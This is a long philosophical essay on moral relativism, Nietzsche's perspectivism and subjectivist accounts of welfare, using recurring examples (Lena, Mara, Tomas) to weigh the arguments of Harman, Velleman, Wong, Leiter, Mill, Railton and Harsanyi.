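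Harman's explanation is neat but slightly disturbing, because it traces part of morality to the bargaining power of the rich. He says that he is explaining this feature of morality, not approving of it. He also says the agreement need not be explicit. In his sense, an agreement exists whenever each member of a group intends to act in a certain way on the understanding that the others intend the same. This explains why people are motivated to keep it, since intending to do something already involves being motivated to do it. But a poor person who accepts the bargain because she has no better offer could still ask why it has any authority over her.

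### Feelings, customs and human nature

Other relativists, such as Jesse Prinz, start from emotion instead of the bargain. Prinz cites psychological studies that link moral judgment to emotion, and concludes that an act is wrong if and only if some observer disapproves of it, and that a speaker's claim that something is wrong is true or false according to that speaker's sentiments. Since people often have opposite feelings about the same act, "It's right" and "It's wrong" can both be true when different people say them. Gowans notes that many philosophers reject the first step of this argument, because a link between judgment and feeling doesn't show that feelings make the judgment true. Fear often accompanies the judgment that ice is thin, but whether the ice is thin doesn't depend on the fear. Prinz's theory also makes moral truth relative to individuals rather than groups, so two sisters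 with the same upbringing could both speak truly when one condemns Mara and the other defends her.

For Velleman, the group matters much more. He compares moral guidance to directions. A walker on Fifth Avenue can use the direction "straight ahead" to reach Washington Square. A complete statement of the same fact, giving the walker's name, position and the time, would not help a walker who didn't know it was about him. Similarly, "wrong" guides action when one Mbuti says it to another, but "wrong for the Mbuti" in an ethnographer's book guides nobody. Velleman thinks that both report the same fact, but only the first presents it from the standpoint of those who have to act. He holds that reasons exist only from such standpoints, just as directions to Washington Square exist only from a particular starting point.

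He thinks all people have a drive to live among others who can make sense of them, and that reasons get their force from this drive. People who interact every day need to be able to guess what will offend one another, what they admire, and when they are joking. So they converge on common responses, and what counts as a reason depends on those responses. A scholar's many citations are a reason to admire her in Greenwich Village, but perhaps not elsewhere.

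In another chapter of the same book, Velleman describes a murder case among the Sherpa. The court had the accused flogged, then flogged him again together with his accuser. When both men stuck to their stories, it settled the matter with dice. The accused won two throws out of three, and the accuser gave him a token gift. According to the ethnographers Velleman quotes, the Sherpa wanted a version of events that would let neighbours go on living together, and weren't trying to establish what had happened. Velleman says everyone went away satisfied, though the first flogging had apparently crippled the accused for life.

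Velleman recognises that an absolutist could explain such a case by differences in circumstances. The Sherpa had no prisons for isolating offenders, so perhaps any village in their position would have the same reason to value peace above truth. The case would support relativism only if the same facts gave people in different communities different reasons. Velleman thinks they do, partly because communities have different conceptions of what an action is, and may even differ in which actions are available. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example of *vranyo*, a Russian kind of untruth that nobody is supposed to believe, though listeners are supposed to pretend to. If Russian speakers distinguish this from other untruths and English speakers don't, then a Russian and an English rule against "lying" forbid slightly different things.

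David Wong holds that people need morality to cooperate and to live good lives as individuals, and that human nature limits which moralities can serve these purposes. Most people are fairly self-interested, for example, so any adequate morality must include some form of reciprocity, or returning good for good. It must also leave room for personal ties such as those of a family, because people become capable agents with a stable identity only within such ties. Several moralities can meet these requirements. Wong contrasts moralities centred on family and community with others centred on individual rights, and notes that they often contain the same values in a different order of priority.

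That fits Lena and her colleague rather well. Both value families and freedom, but they rank them differently. Wong would expect Lena to feel some moral ambivalence, his term for becoming less sure that your own view is uniquely right when you see that someone who disagrees with you is being reasonable. He takes this experience as evidence that there is more than one true morality, though an objectivist could take it as evidence that the question is hard.

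### Whether reason could settle the matter

Harman, Prinz and Wong rely on the premise that some moral disagreements would remain even if everyone involved were fully informed and thinking clearly. Velleman relies on it less, because he doubts that distant communities share enough concepts to disagree in the strict sense. But he still has to claim that nothing makes one way of life rationally binding on everyone.

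Objectivists reply that when people disagree about morality, at least one side has usually got the facts wrong or reasoned badly, often because of prejudice or self-interest. Suppose the colleague's community believes that a family's dead can't rest while a daughter is away. Lena might condemn the trip too if she believed this, so the dispute is really about what happens to the dead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who condemn homosexuality because they believe it leads to eternal damnation. It also reports a related argument by the psychologist Karl Duncker. He argued that when people in one society kill an aged parent to spare the parent suffering, the act has a different meaning from what another society calls murder, so the two societies don't necessarily have conflicting values.

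These explanations work for many disagreements, and relativists don't deny it. But it is often difficult to show that they work for a particular case. It is easy to say that slave owners defended slavery out of self-interest, and harder to show that an error explains why one community puts family above freedom and another does the reverse. Harman admits that some psychological theories support his second premise and others count against it. He concludes only that nobody has a strong case against it.

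An objectivist can also try to supply a standard that any reasonable person must accept, such as a principle derived from practical reason, following Kant, or an account of the virtues that human beings need, following Aristotle. Relativists answer that philosophers have argued about these theories for as long as people have argued about moral questions such as polygamy, and have been no more successful in settling them. But if persistent disagreement among reasonable people counts against objective truth in morality, it should also count against objective truth about relativism. Some relativists accept this and claim only that relativism is true within certain frameworks. Others hope that the debate about relativism will be easier to settle than moral debates, which seems optimistic given how long it has lasted.

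Donald Davidson's argument is more ambitious, since it implies that moral disagreement could never be very extensive. Suppose a translator decides that a foreign word means "tree", then finds that the speakers seem to have hundreds of false beliefs about trees. At some point she should conclude that the word means something else. Davidson argued that to translate people at all, she has to assume that they agree with her about most things, and he thought this applied to "good" and "wrong" as much as to "tree". If a society seemed to reject everything she considers moral, she would have misunderstood its moral words.

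One reply is that moral words may be more like "amusing" than like "tree". If another people laughs at different things, we don't immediately conclude that we have mistranslated their word for "amusing". Another reply is that Davidson's argument may secure agreement only on very basic evaluations. That much seems right, and Velleman, who builds on Davidson's ideas about interpretation, reaches a similar conclusion. He expects every community to have mores that outsiders can recognise as a version of morality, in some cases an appalling one, partly because all human beings dislike pain and separation. But a translator could find that the colleague's people condemn cruelty and value courage, yet still want Mara to stay at home.

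### Arguing, dissenting and belonging

Some versions of relativism make moral disagreement disappear, which is awkward if relativism is supposed to explain it. If the speaker's context fixes the standard, the colleague is saying that going violates her community's code, Lena is saying that it doesn't violate hers, and both could accept both statements. The emotivist philosopher Charles Stevenson raised this objection and suggested that moral disputes are clashes of attitude, not belief. A relativist can say the same about this dispute, since Lena favours the trip and her colleague opposes it. Lyons thought that this wouldn't work, because moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs. If the colleague opposes the trip only because it breaks her community's rules, it's unclear why her attitude should conflict with Lena's.

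Harman partly concedes the point. He says that two relativists who argue about whether something is wrong presuppose that they share a morality. If they find that they don't, they have to stop or say explicitly which morality they mean. For people who aren't relativists, he uses an analogy with physics. Newtonians believed that an object's mass is the same in every frame of reference. A modern physicist can still count a Newtonian's statement about mass as correct if the matching relativistic statement is correct in the Newtonian's own frame. Likewise, Harman counts a non-relativist's moral judgment as right if the matching relative judgment is right by that person's morality. Two such judgments can then conflict and both be right. *What Is Harman Style Relativism* objects that this depends on a theory of how to assign truth conditions to other people's judgments, which Harman hasn't supplied.

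Velleman accepts that no claim is in dispute, but says a practical disagreement remains. In his example, the Kikuyu permit female circumcision and the Mbuti don't, and they disagree about how to treat young women even if each group speaks truly about its own norms. This lets the relativist keep much of what we ordinarily call disagreement, since Lena and her colleague still can't both have their way about the hut. But it also means that most people misunderstand what they are doing when they argue about morality, and a relativist who says this is no longer just describing what people already mean.

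The objection about dissidents is more serious. If "wrong" means "against the standards of our society", then a person who rejects those standards seems to be wrong by definition. Relativists usually reply that a society's basic standards may condemn what most of its members accept. Harman imagines a society where everyone, including the slaves, takes hereditary slavery for granted. The society's other principles, combined with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves, but a myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. An abolitionist there is right by the society's own basic standards, and the owners ought to free their slaves even before anyone notices the conflict.

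Harman then imagines a second society whose agreement contains nothing against slavery. Outsiders can say that this society is unjust and that slavery ought not to exist there, but in his view they can't properly say that it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves. He thinks such a society is unlikely, because treating people differently according to their birth is arbitrary, and people try to make their attitudes cohere. That may be too hopeful, since people have tolerated a great deal of arbitrariness when they benefited from it. Similarly, Velleman's dissident can call her neighbours' admiration for the rich misplaced, but her attempt to justify herself will "fall flat" unless her reasons eventually connect with something they ordinarily care about. So these relativists can support a reformer who appeals to values her society already holds, but they have much less to offer one who rejects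 those values.

It is also unclear which society is Mara's. She belongs to a family and a town, and perhaps also to a church and a climbing club, and these may disagree about the winter. There is no neutral way to divide humanity into the groups that count. Members of a group also differ among themselves, which makes it hard to say what the group's standards are. Velleman writes as if each person belonged to exactly one community, and admits that this idealisation is false but helpful. Harman allows that a person may accept two moralities at once, and mentions Antigone, who in Sophocles' play must choose between burying her brother and obeying the king. He says that conflicting judgments about her can both be true if she accepts both moralities, which is consistent but doesn't help her choose.

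A relativist could avoid the problem by making moral truth relative to each individual. But many relativists value their view because it makes morality more than personal opinion, and they would lose that advantage. They would also have to explain how a person can discover that her own values were mistaken, as people often seem to do.

### Positions that are only partly relativist

David Copp's theory connects relativism with the universal needs that Doyal and Gough tried to list. He holds that an act is wrong only in relation to the justified moral code of some society, and that a code is justified only if the society would be rationally required to choose it. The choice depends partly on the society's values, which vary, and partly on its basic needs, which Copp thinks are the same for every society. For example, every society needs to maintain its population and its system of cooperation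 across generations. Any justified code will also help people meet their basic needs, such as survival, self-respect and friendship. Because needs count for more than other values, he expects justified codes to be quite similar.

The dissident can now argue that her society's actual code isn't the one it has most reason to choose, even if all her neighbours accept it. But the expected similarity depends on how much weight needs carry. A society that prized honour far above survival might have reason to choose a very different code, unless Copp can show that its priorities are irrational.

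Philippa Foot moved from objectivism to a mixed position. She had argued that there are limits on what can count as a virtue, just as there are on what can count as rude. Critics replied that if courage means facing difficulty for the sake of some good, warriors and pacifists both admire it but disagree about which acts show it. If it means facing death in battle, pacifists don't admire it at all. Foot still held that human nature and the concept of morality make some moral judgments objectively true, including that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong. But she later allowed that other moral judgments may be true by one society's standards and false by another's, as with standards of beauty.

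An objectivist might reply that Foot doesn't need relative truth even for these cases. If human nature leaves two customs equally acceptable, it could be true for everyone that both are permissible. This seems a good answer where people can tolerate both customs. It is less good where each side thinks the other's custom is forbidden, because then the objectivist has to say that both sides are mistaken.

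Copp and Foot separate the relative from the objective by what a moral judgment is based on, whereas Bernard Williams considered how far the judge is from the people judged. He rejected the view that ethical outlooks are valid only relative to a society. But he distinguished real confrontations, where we could adopt the outlook without losing our grip on reality, from notional ones, where we couldn't. Nobody today could live as a medieval samurai, so he thought it inappropriate to call the samurai's outlook just or unjust. He called this position the relativism of distance.

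Williams's view doesn't excuse Lena from judging her colleague's community. She could marry into it next year, so the confrontation is real and she has to decide what she thinks of its rules. Williams is surely right that there is little practical point in blaming the samurai. But a judgment can be appropriate even when it has no practical point, and it isn't clear why "unjust" should stop applying to an outlook once nobody can adopt it. Copp and Foot seem to have more useful views on this question, because they tie the limits of relativism to what happens to people under a code rather than to when those people lived.

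### Experiments on what ordinary people think

Philosophers on both sides of the debate over relativism have claimed that ordinary opinion supports them. If most people believe that moral questions have one right answer, relativism is harder to defend, at least as an account of what they mean. Gowans reviews experiments by psychologists and philosophers that test whether people believe this. Participants usually read a moral statement, learn that two people disagree about it, and say whether at most one of the two can be correct. Those who say yes count as objectivists, and those who say both could be correct count as non-objectivists. Several of these studies found many objectivists but also a significant number of non-objectivists.

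In studies published in 2008 and 2010, Goodwin and Darley found that people were more likely to be objectivists about robbery than about abortion. People also tended to treat an issue as objective when they held their view strongly and when they believed others shared it. This makes the answers harder to interpret, since some participants may have been reporting how confident they felt or how settled the question seemed. In a 2013 study, Wright and colleagues let participants decide for themselves which issues counted as moral. Answers still varied across issues, so the variation doesn't arise only because researchers and participants classify issues differently.

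Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) varied the cultures of the people who disagreed. Participants were more likely to say that only one side could be right when both sides came from the same culture than when they came from very different ones. This is closer to a test of relativism itself, because someone who believes in a single moral truth for everybody has no obvious reason to change her answer when one of the disputants comes from another culture. She might do so, however, if she suspects that this disputant is thinking of a different sort of act, as Duncker would expect. The result also suggests that some apparent objectivists in other studies assumed that the two sides shared a moral framework, and might have answered differently about people who didn't.

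Answers also shift with the participants' situation and motives. People in competitive interactions gave more objectivist answers than people in cooperative ones, and participants who were more open to experience tended to be less objectivist. Rose and Nichols (2019) found evidence that a desire to punish produces objectivist intuitions. If wanting to punish somebody makes a person's answer more objectivist, that answer is weak evidence for objectivism, though it may be good evidence about what she means when she is angry.

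A 2018 project by Cova and colleagues found that experimental philosophy has a comparatively high rate of successful replication, and Wright replicated some of the findings on moral objectivity that same year. Some of the studies, including the one by Sarkissian and colleagues, used more varied samples than the American undergraduates psychologists often rely on. A more basic problem is that a relativist would answer "both could be correct", but so might someone who thinks moral claims are neither true nor false.

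Reviewers disagree about how best to interpret the evidence overall. Beebe (2022) and Park (2022) argue that many or even most people accept some form of relativism. Others, including Pölzler and Wright, think the same person may be an objectivist about some issues and a relativist about others. If they are right, no single theory of what "wrong" means will fit everything people say, and philosophers who defend objectivism because it matches common sense will have to specify which part of common sense they mean.

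## Perspectivism: values as the expression of a kind of person

A relativist would have Lena find out which group's code applies to Mara. The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) would have asked what kind of person lives well by that code. He thought that people's values grow out of their bodies and drives, mostly without their noticing. His own poor health also gave him reason to be interested in what suits a particular body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*, headaches, nausea and bad eyesight forced him to resign his professorship in 1879, and he then kept moving to find a climate that would improve his health.

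Nietzsche never systematically set out perspectivism, the view that all valuing comes from a standpoint and that people can still compare standpoints. He used the word only once in his published works, as Knoll notes in *Nietzsche’s Perspectivism as an Epistemological and Meta-Ethical Position*, so scholars have to assemble the view from short passages in several books, and they disagree about the result.

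### Cornaro's diet and the moralist's portrait

In *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche discusses the Italian writer Cornaro, who recommended his own meagre diet as the way to a long and happy life. Nietzsche thinks Cornaro mixed up cause and effect. Cornaro had an extraordinarily slow metabolism, which made him ill whenever he ate more, so he had little choice but to eat lightly. Most people who copied him would be underfed. Aristotle made a similar point about Milo's dinner, but Nietzsche extends it from diets to moralities.

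He had already done so in *The Gay Science*. An ancient Stoic had called virtue the health of the soul, and Nietzsche proposes changing this to "your virtue is the health of your soul", because he doesn't believe in health as such. He writes that there are countless healths of the body, that doctors should give up the idea of a normal diet, and that the soul's health in one person "could look like its opposite in another person" (the passage is reproduced in Crealectics' *Nietzsche’s Approach to Philosophical Health*, 2021). Mara's winter alone might be an example, since the same winter could be a symptom of something wrong in Tomas.

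Huenemann's *Nietzsche and the Perspective of Life* begins with a ruder passage from *Twilight of the Idols*, in which Nietzsche calls it naive to say how human beings should be. Reality offers "a captivating treasury of types", he says, but the moralist wishes they were all different and paints his own portrait on the wall as the model for everyone.

In section 43 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche imagines future philosophers who would find it distasteful if their truth had to be a truth for everybody. In section 214 he expects people like himself to have only those virtues that agree with their deepest inclinations and needs. In section 221 he attacks any unselfish morality meant to apply unconditionally to everyone, because he thinks the question is always who the person is and who the other person is. In section 228 he writes that "the demand of one morality for all is detrimental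 to the higher men". The phrase "higher men" introduces a ranking of people, which the sections on diet and health don't need.

### Seeing with more eyes

The best-known statement of perspectivism is in the third essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), section 12. There Nietzsche attacks the ideal of a knower without desires or interests. He compares such a knower to an eye that looks in no particular direction, which he argues wouldn't see anything. He holds that all knowing, like all seeing, is from a particular perspective.

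Nietzsche thinks that people understand a thing better the more feelings they bring to it and "the more eyes, different eyes" they can turn on it, so he doesn't conclude that every view is as good as any other. He even calls this objectivity, though he puts the word in quotation marks. It requires people to control their likes and dislikes well enough to take them up and put them down again. Knoll compares it to studying a difficult text, which a student understands better after reading several commentators, even if she disagrees with all of them.

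Lena likes company, so her first reaction to the hut is a shudder. Nietzsche would tell her to admit this reaction and add other people's to it. She could ask Mara's climbing partner, Mara's mother, and somebody who tried such a winter and hated it. She would then know much more about what solitude does to people, but she might still not know how much any of it matters, which becomes a problem for perspectivism later on.

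### The case against one code for everyone

Put together, these passages suggest an argument in four steps.

1. People differ in their drives and physical constitution.
2. Values help or harm a life of a particular kind, depending on those drives and that constitution.
3. A moral code that helps one kind of person can therefore harm another.
4. Anybody who demands that all people live by one code owes them a defence of that demand, and nobody has yet given an adequate one.

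How much people differ is an empirical question, but hardly anyone would deny the first step outright. The third is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* presents the reading of Brian Leiter, who raises a difficulty he calls the Harm Puzzle. Nietzsche thinks that great achievements require suffering, and that a morality of compassion therefore harms the people capable of them. But a compassionate morality is meant to promote people's well-being. If a young composer would be better off with some suffering, why couldn't the morality allow an exception for her?

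Leiter answers that Nietzsche is concerned with what a moral culture does to people, regardless of what its theory permits. A composer who grows up hearing that suffering is bad and comfort is good will apply this to herself and spend her energy on feeling better instead of on composing. That could well happen, but it is an empirical claim. Nietzsche seems to have generalised from his own case, since his worst years of illness were also his most productive. That evidence leaves out people whose illness stopped them from working.

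The answer also means that the argument counts against specific codes, such as one that requires everybody to be modest or to put family first, but not against a general principle like Lena's, that she should do what makes each person's life go well. Mill, for example, valued individuality highly and was a utilitarian.

As for the fourth step, Nietzsche thought that Europeans had mistaken their own morality for morality itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his contrast between two patterns of judgment. Ancient aristocrats called their own excellences "good" and ordinary people "bad", and it never occurred to them that everyone should be excellent. People who judge by the later pattern start from "evil", meaning harm to other people, and make the same demands of everyone. In Nietzsche's account, resentful, powerless people invented the second pattern to condemn the first.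 If anything like this is true, the morality of equal demands is one historical product among others. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he calls the "science of morality" young and fumbling, and complains that philosophers tried to supply foundations for a morality whose content they had never questioned.

This criticism is harsh on Kant and the utilitarians, who did offer defences. Showing that a code harms somebody also isn't enough to discredit it. A law against burglary harms burglars, but few people consider that an objection to the law. Some rules can be defended to people of every kind, because everyone needs protection from others. So the argument requires moralists to justify their demands, but it doesn't show that they will always fail. They will probably find it much easier to justify a rule against violence than a rule against spending the winter alone.

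### Kinds of people instead of cultures

In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche calls it childish to infer from the differences between nations' moralities that no morality is binding. Huddleston, in *Nietzsche's Meta-axiology*, uses this passage against readers who think Nietzsche argued from disagreement to scepticism. The passage also separates Nietzsche from the usual relativist. Two sisters raised in the same house and religion can be different kinds of people in his sense, while Mara may have more in common with a medieval hermit than with either sister.

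Nietzsche also discusses whole peoples. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, each people has its own table of values, which it invented to preserve itself. But he treats such a table as something to explain and evaluate, and he doesn't think a code is the right one to live by just because a people accepts it.

Suppose Mara grew up believing that solitude is selfish and still believes it. Under agent relativism, that belief and her people's code could make it wrong for her to go. Nietzsche would say that she has absorbed a morality that suits somebody else and is making herself ill with it. According to Leiter, Nietzsche most wanted to reach readers like her, who wrongly believed that ordinary morality was good for them.

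Nietzsche also ranks perspectives by at least three measures. One is honesty. In *The Antichrist*, he accuses theologians of closing their eyes to themselves to avoid seeing what is false in their outlook. Another is breadth, as in the passage about using more eyes. A third is whether a perspective strengthens or weakens the life of the person who holds it. These measures can conflict, since a narrow and slightly dishonest outlook may keep someone cheerful and active for decades.

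### Four readings of the ranking

If Nietzsche thinks some ways of valuing are better than others, does he think this is true or only his preference?

Leiter thinks that Nietzsche is an anti-realist, who denies that there are objective facts about value. On this reading, facts about a person's body and unconscious drives fully explain that person's moral judgments, so there is no reason to suppose that moral facts exist as well. The same goes for Nietzsche's own judgments, including his division of people into higher and lower. If somebody heard that morality had prevented the greatest human lives and replied "So much the better for morality!", Nietzsche would have nothing further to say to them. Leiter points out that Nietzsche constantly calls Christian claims about the world false, but doesn't use this language when he attacks Christian values.

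Huddleston doubts that the texts require this reading of Nietzsche. Nietzsche often treats values as matters of taste, but he was a snob, and snobs think some tastes are better than others. He also writes that nature is "always valueless" and that human beings gave it value. Huddleston suggests that this may be a remark about values as human institutions. Nature contains no money or museums either, but that leaves open whether a particular museum is any good. In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche calls the theologians' perspective faulty and says they have turned value judgments upside down, along with "true" and "false". This passage seems to count against Leiter's point about language, although Nietzsche is partly referring to the theologians' belief in God.

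Huddleston himself concludes only that Nietzsche may have believed his values were really better without having a theory of what made them so. This seems right as a reading of the texts, which contain too little to settle the matter, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to accept Nietzsche's ranking.

In his 1985 book on Nietzsche, Alexander Nehamas argues that Nietzsche objects to any morality that presents one way of life as right for everybody, and so can't recommend a model for everybody himself. On this reading, Nietzsche instead shows one possible life through the character that emerges from his books. Leiter replies that Nietzsche describes the people he admires at length, in many places, and that he objects to universality only because of the harm it does, so one code for all would be unobjectionable if people were alike in the relevant ways. The sentence from section 228 supports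 Leiter, since it names the people who are harmed.

Knoll agrees with Leiter that Nietzsche denies moral facts. Knoll reads perspectivism as a position on the status of values as well as a theory of knowledge. On this reading, people create values from the standpoint of their needs, and every judgment for or against something is partial and therefore a little unjust to it. But Knoll denies that this makes Nietzsche a relativist, because wider perspectives do more justice to things than narrow ones. In his example, a priest tells a miserable man that he is being punished for his sins, while Nietzsche says the man has a physiological depression. Knoll thinks Nietzsche's account is more adequate. It probably is as an explanation of why the man suffers, but it leaves open whether a life with less suffering is better, which is the kind of question that divides Nietzsche from the moralists.

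Despite their disputes, none of the four readings attributes to Nietzsche the view that one detailed way of life is best for everyone. Huddleston calls the rejection of that view anti-Procrusteanism, after the robber in Greek legend who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit his bed. He distinguishes two versions of it. The weaker claim is that the best life for Mara depends on what she is like, including what she already values. The stronger claim is that a life is best for her *because* it is best from her perspective. Huddleston thinks Nietzsche may accept the first but doubts he accepts the second, because a person's perspective can be badly wrong. The weaker claim is much like the point about shoe sizes, and Lena can use it without deciding whether there are objective values.

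### Whether perspectivism refutes itself

If all knowledge comes from a perspective, then perspectivism does too. Critics have concluded that it is either false or just one more opinion, and they have made much the same objection to relativism about truth.

Knoll replies that Nietzsche offers perspectivism as one interpretation among several and argues that it is better than its rivals. Nietzsche argues against philosophers from Plato to Hegel, who thought that human reason had a link to the divine, and against Kant's idea of things as they are in themselves. A view held from one perspective can still be more accurate than another, just as some photographs of a house are less misleading than others even though each is taken from an angle. Knoll admits that Nietzsche can't prove perspectivism to be *the* correct account, since nobody can step outside human thinking to check.

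This answers the charge of contradiction, but Nietzsche sometimes makes a stronger claim. He writes in *The Gay Science* that human beings have no organ for truth and know only as much as is useful to the herd. If that applied to all knowledge, it would apply to his own theory of morality too. Knoll restricts it to claims about the ultimate nature of the world, and points out that Nietzsche elsewhere praises the art of reading facts without falsifying them. The restriction is sensible, though it makes Nietzsche less radical than he sounds. The argument against a single moral code for everyone requires only the restricted version, because it depends on ordinary claims about how people differ and what harms them.

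### Life as the measure

Nietzsche's ranking of moralities may be a bigger problem. He mocks the moralist for measuring everybody by one standard, but he then judges moralities by whether they serve life. Huenemann asks how Nietzsche can do this without becoming a moralist himself.

Huenemann answers by first treating Life as if it were an agent with interests of its own. Anything that interprets its surroundings and prefers some outcomes to others counts as having a perspective, including wasps and possibly chess programs. Life favours whatever increases the strength or number of things with perspectives. All living beings share this interest to some extent, which might seem to give it authority over them. But Huenemann recognises that a Christian or a Kantian could reply that morality is valuable precisely because it lets people rise above nature.

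So Nietzsche falls back on a practical argument. Comparing perspectives always requires some further value. Astronomers could compare the systems of Copernicus and Ptolemy because both sides wanted accurate predictions. Where people share no such value, somebody has to propose one, and Nietzsche proposes life. He can't prove this is the right choice. But he thinks Christianity leads people to value truth above everything, which leads in turn to nihilism, the belief that nothing is worth anything. People who want to avoid nihilism then have a reason to try his alternative.

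This position is more honest than claiming to speak for nature, but it will persuade only those who accept Nietzsche's psychology and share his fear. Tomas, who likes his friends and his dinner at seven, doesn't seem to be sliding into nihilism. "Strength or number" is also ambiguous, which is a problem because the herd that Nietzsche despises does rather well if numbers count.

A better reply may be that one standard doesn't imply one code, as with Aristotle's trainer. Nietzsche could ask of every morality whether it strengthens the person who lives by it, and get different answers for Mara and Tomas. This reply fits his later writing, in which he treats health as the ability to recover from setbacks and even profit from them, but it is harder to reconcile with his earlier statement that there is no health as such. If he keeps the general standard, he is closer to the universalists about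 needs than he would have liked.

### Whether people come in fixed types

Leiter attributes to Nietzsche a "Doctrine of Types", according to which each person has a fixed constitution of body and mind that makes them a particular type of person. In Nietzsche's image, values grow from people as fruit grows from a tree. Leiter allows that drives may get stronger or weaker over a lifetime, but the doctrine is still a strong claim without much evidence to support it.

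Nietzsche complicates the idea that values express a kind of person. In the passage on health, he describes each person as "unique and incomparable", which suggests that there are as many kinds as there are people. In *Daybreak*, he says that the same drive can feel like cowardice to someone whose culture despises it and like humility to a Christian. Cristy (2023), in *Nietzsche on the good of cultural change*, discusses a section of *Beyond Good and Evil* where Nietzsche says that a human type becomes fixed only after a people has struggled for a long time under harsh conditions, and that the people start to vary when life gets easier. Nietzsche adds that where populations mix, individuals inherit conflicting values and struggle with them internally. He often writes about this in terms of race and blood, but Cristy argues that his claims make more sense as claims about upbringing and culture.

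The argument against a single moral code for everyone can hold even if people don't fall into fixed types, as long as they differ in lasting ways that affect what is good for them. Similarly, shoe shops need to stock different sizes even if feet don't fall into natural kinds.

If people's types aren't fixed, though, the moralist has a new reply. If upbringing shapes people's drives, a town that values company can raise children who thrive on it, and its code will fit most of them. The code would still harm the few whom upbringing couldn't change, and perhaps people like Mara, who grew up elsewhere. But the moralist could reasonably ask why the town should change its code when it can partly shape its members to fit it. Nietzsche could answer only by judging the people the town produces, which means relying on his ranking again.

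### Nietzsche's hierarchy

Nietzsche rejected human equality and cared above all about a few exceptional people, among whom he counted Goethe, Beethoven, Napoleon and himself. According to Leiter, these people are solitary, devote themselves to one great project, recover well from setbacks, would gladly live their whole lives again, and revere themselves. Nietzsche writes that someone striving for greatness treats other people as means, obstacles or temporary resting places. The philosopher Thomas Hurka calls the underlying principle "maximax", which measures the world by the excellence of its best individuals and ignores the total or average. Leiter doubts that Nietzsche had a political programme for putting this principle into practice, but Leiter's reading does not make the values egalitarian.

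None of this follows from the premise that people need different things. Cornaro's slow metabolism didn't make him better or worse than a man who needed a large dinner. The third step of the argument also applies in both directions, since a code designed for Mara would make Tomas miserable. Nietzsche partly concedes this in a notebook entry, where he says that the herd's ideas should rule in the herd but not reach beyond it. To get from difference to rank, he has to add that the excellence of a few matters more than the welfare of everyone else. An egalitarian can accept all four steps, reject that addition, and conclude that Mara and Tomas have an equal claim to a life that suits them.

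The addition would at least help Lena with her budget, because she could use it to decide whose life to favour. But she wouldn't necessarily favour Mara's. Nietzsche admired solitude in people who used it for something great, and Mara may be alone only because she likes mountains.

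## The individual as judge of their own good

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that anyone with tolerable common sense and experience should arrange life in their own way, and that this way is best for them simply "because it is his own mode". A liking for mountains would therefore be reason enough to live among them. Nietzsche asked much more of people, since he wanted to know what they made of their solitude.

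### Experiments of living

Mill argues that the same way of living can keep one person alert and active and crush all inner life in another. He compares people to plants, which can't all thrive in one climate. Since nobody is an infallible judge of which life suits whom, he wants people to be free to try "experiments of living", at their own risk and without injuring others.

Mill thinks a sensible person gives customs some weight, because they are evidence of what other people have learned. But the people who formed a custom may have had too little experience or drawn the wrong lesson from it, or the lesson may be right for most people but wrong for someone with an unusual character. Even when a custom suits a person, following it merely because it is the custom gives no practice in choosing, and Mill thinks judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use.

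Mill hopes that other people will also benefit from the experiments by copying whatever works. If people differ as much as he thinks, though, Mara's winter will show whether the hut suits her but very little about whether it would suit Tomas. Mill admits that few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them. But the case for letting Mara judge her own life doesn't depend on anyone copying her.

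Mill is an imperfect defender of individual preferences, though. He complains that most of his contemporaries had no inclinations except for the customary, so asking them what they wanted would mostly have revealed what their neighbours did. He also has his own ideal of a person who grows on all sides like a tree. Someone who copied her neighbours would fall short of it, however much she enjoyed her life.

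### A good that leaves the person cold

Subjectivism about welfare makes a person's good depend on that person's own attitudes. Sobel (2009) states the view more exactly in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, saying that something is good for a person *because* she has the right sort of desire for it. Thirst is a fairly reliable sign that somebody needs water, but it isn't what makes water good for them. If Mara loves solitude, however, a subjectivist thinks that solitude is good for her because she loves it.

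The best-known support for this view is a requirement from Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986). Whatever is good for a person in itself must connect with something the person would find attractive, at least if rational and aware. Denying this, Railton wrote in a passage quoted in Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious and pointless, whose family manipulates her, and whose religion only shames her. Work, family and religion may be good for most people, but it would be strange to insist that Ann's are good for her.

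Philosophers disagree about what the requirement demands. On one reading, which Fanciullo takes from Dale Dorsey, a thing is good for a person only if the person values it. Fanciullo thinks this is too strong, because babies and dogs probably don't value anything in that sense, yet things can go well or badly for them. He proposes instead that having the good must involve some positive feeling. On this view, a man who sees no value in friendship could still be better off for having friends if he has felt a great deal of joy and affection with them.

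Fanciullo's reading also excludes some desires. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a man with a bare urge to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music and sees nothing good in what he is doing. It is hard to believe that he benefits each time he turns one on.

Some philosophers reject the requirement altogether. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments by Connie Rosati that nothing can be good in itself for a person who is incapable of caring about it, and finds that none succeeds. Ann's case still seems persuasive, but it suggests only that something good for a person must engage them. Subjectivists also need to show that it is good *because* it engages them.

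### What Ron would want if he knew

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, goes further than Railton's requirement. His principle of preference autonomy is that, in deciding what is good or bad for somebody, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He accepts that people sometimes want what is bad for them, but only in the sense that what they are now pursuing conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

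Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medication A is the best treatment, but Ron wrongly believes that B is and asks for B, which would hardly work at all. If his good depended on his actual preferences, B would be better for him. Harsanyi therefore uses informed preferences instead, the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Ron's informed preference is for A. His doctor knows more about pneumonia than he does, but can correct him by appealing to Ron's own wish to get well.

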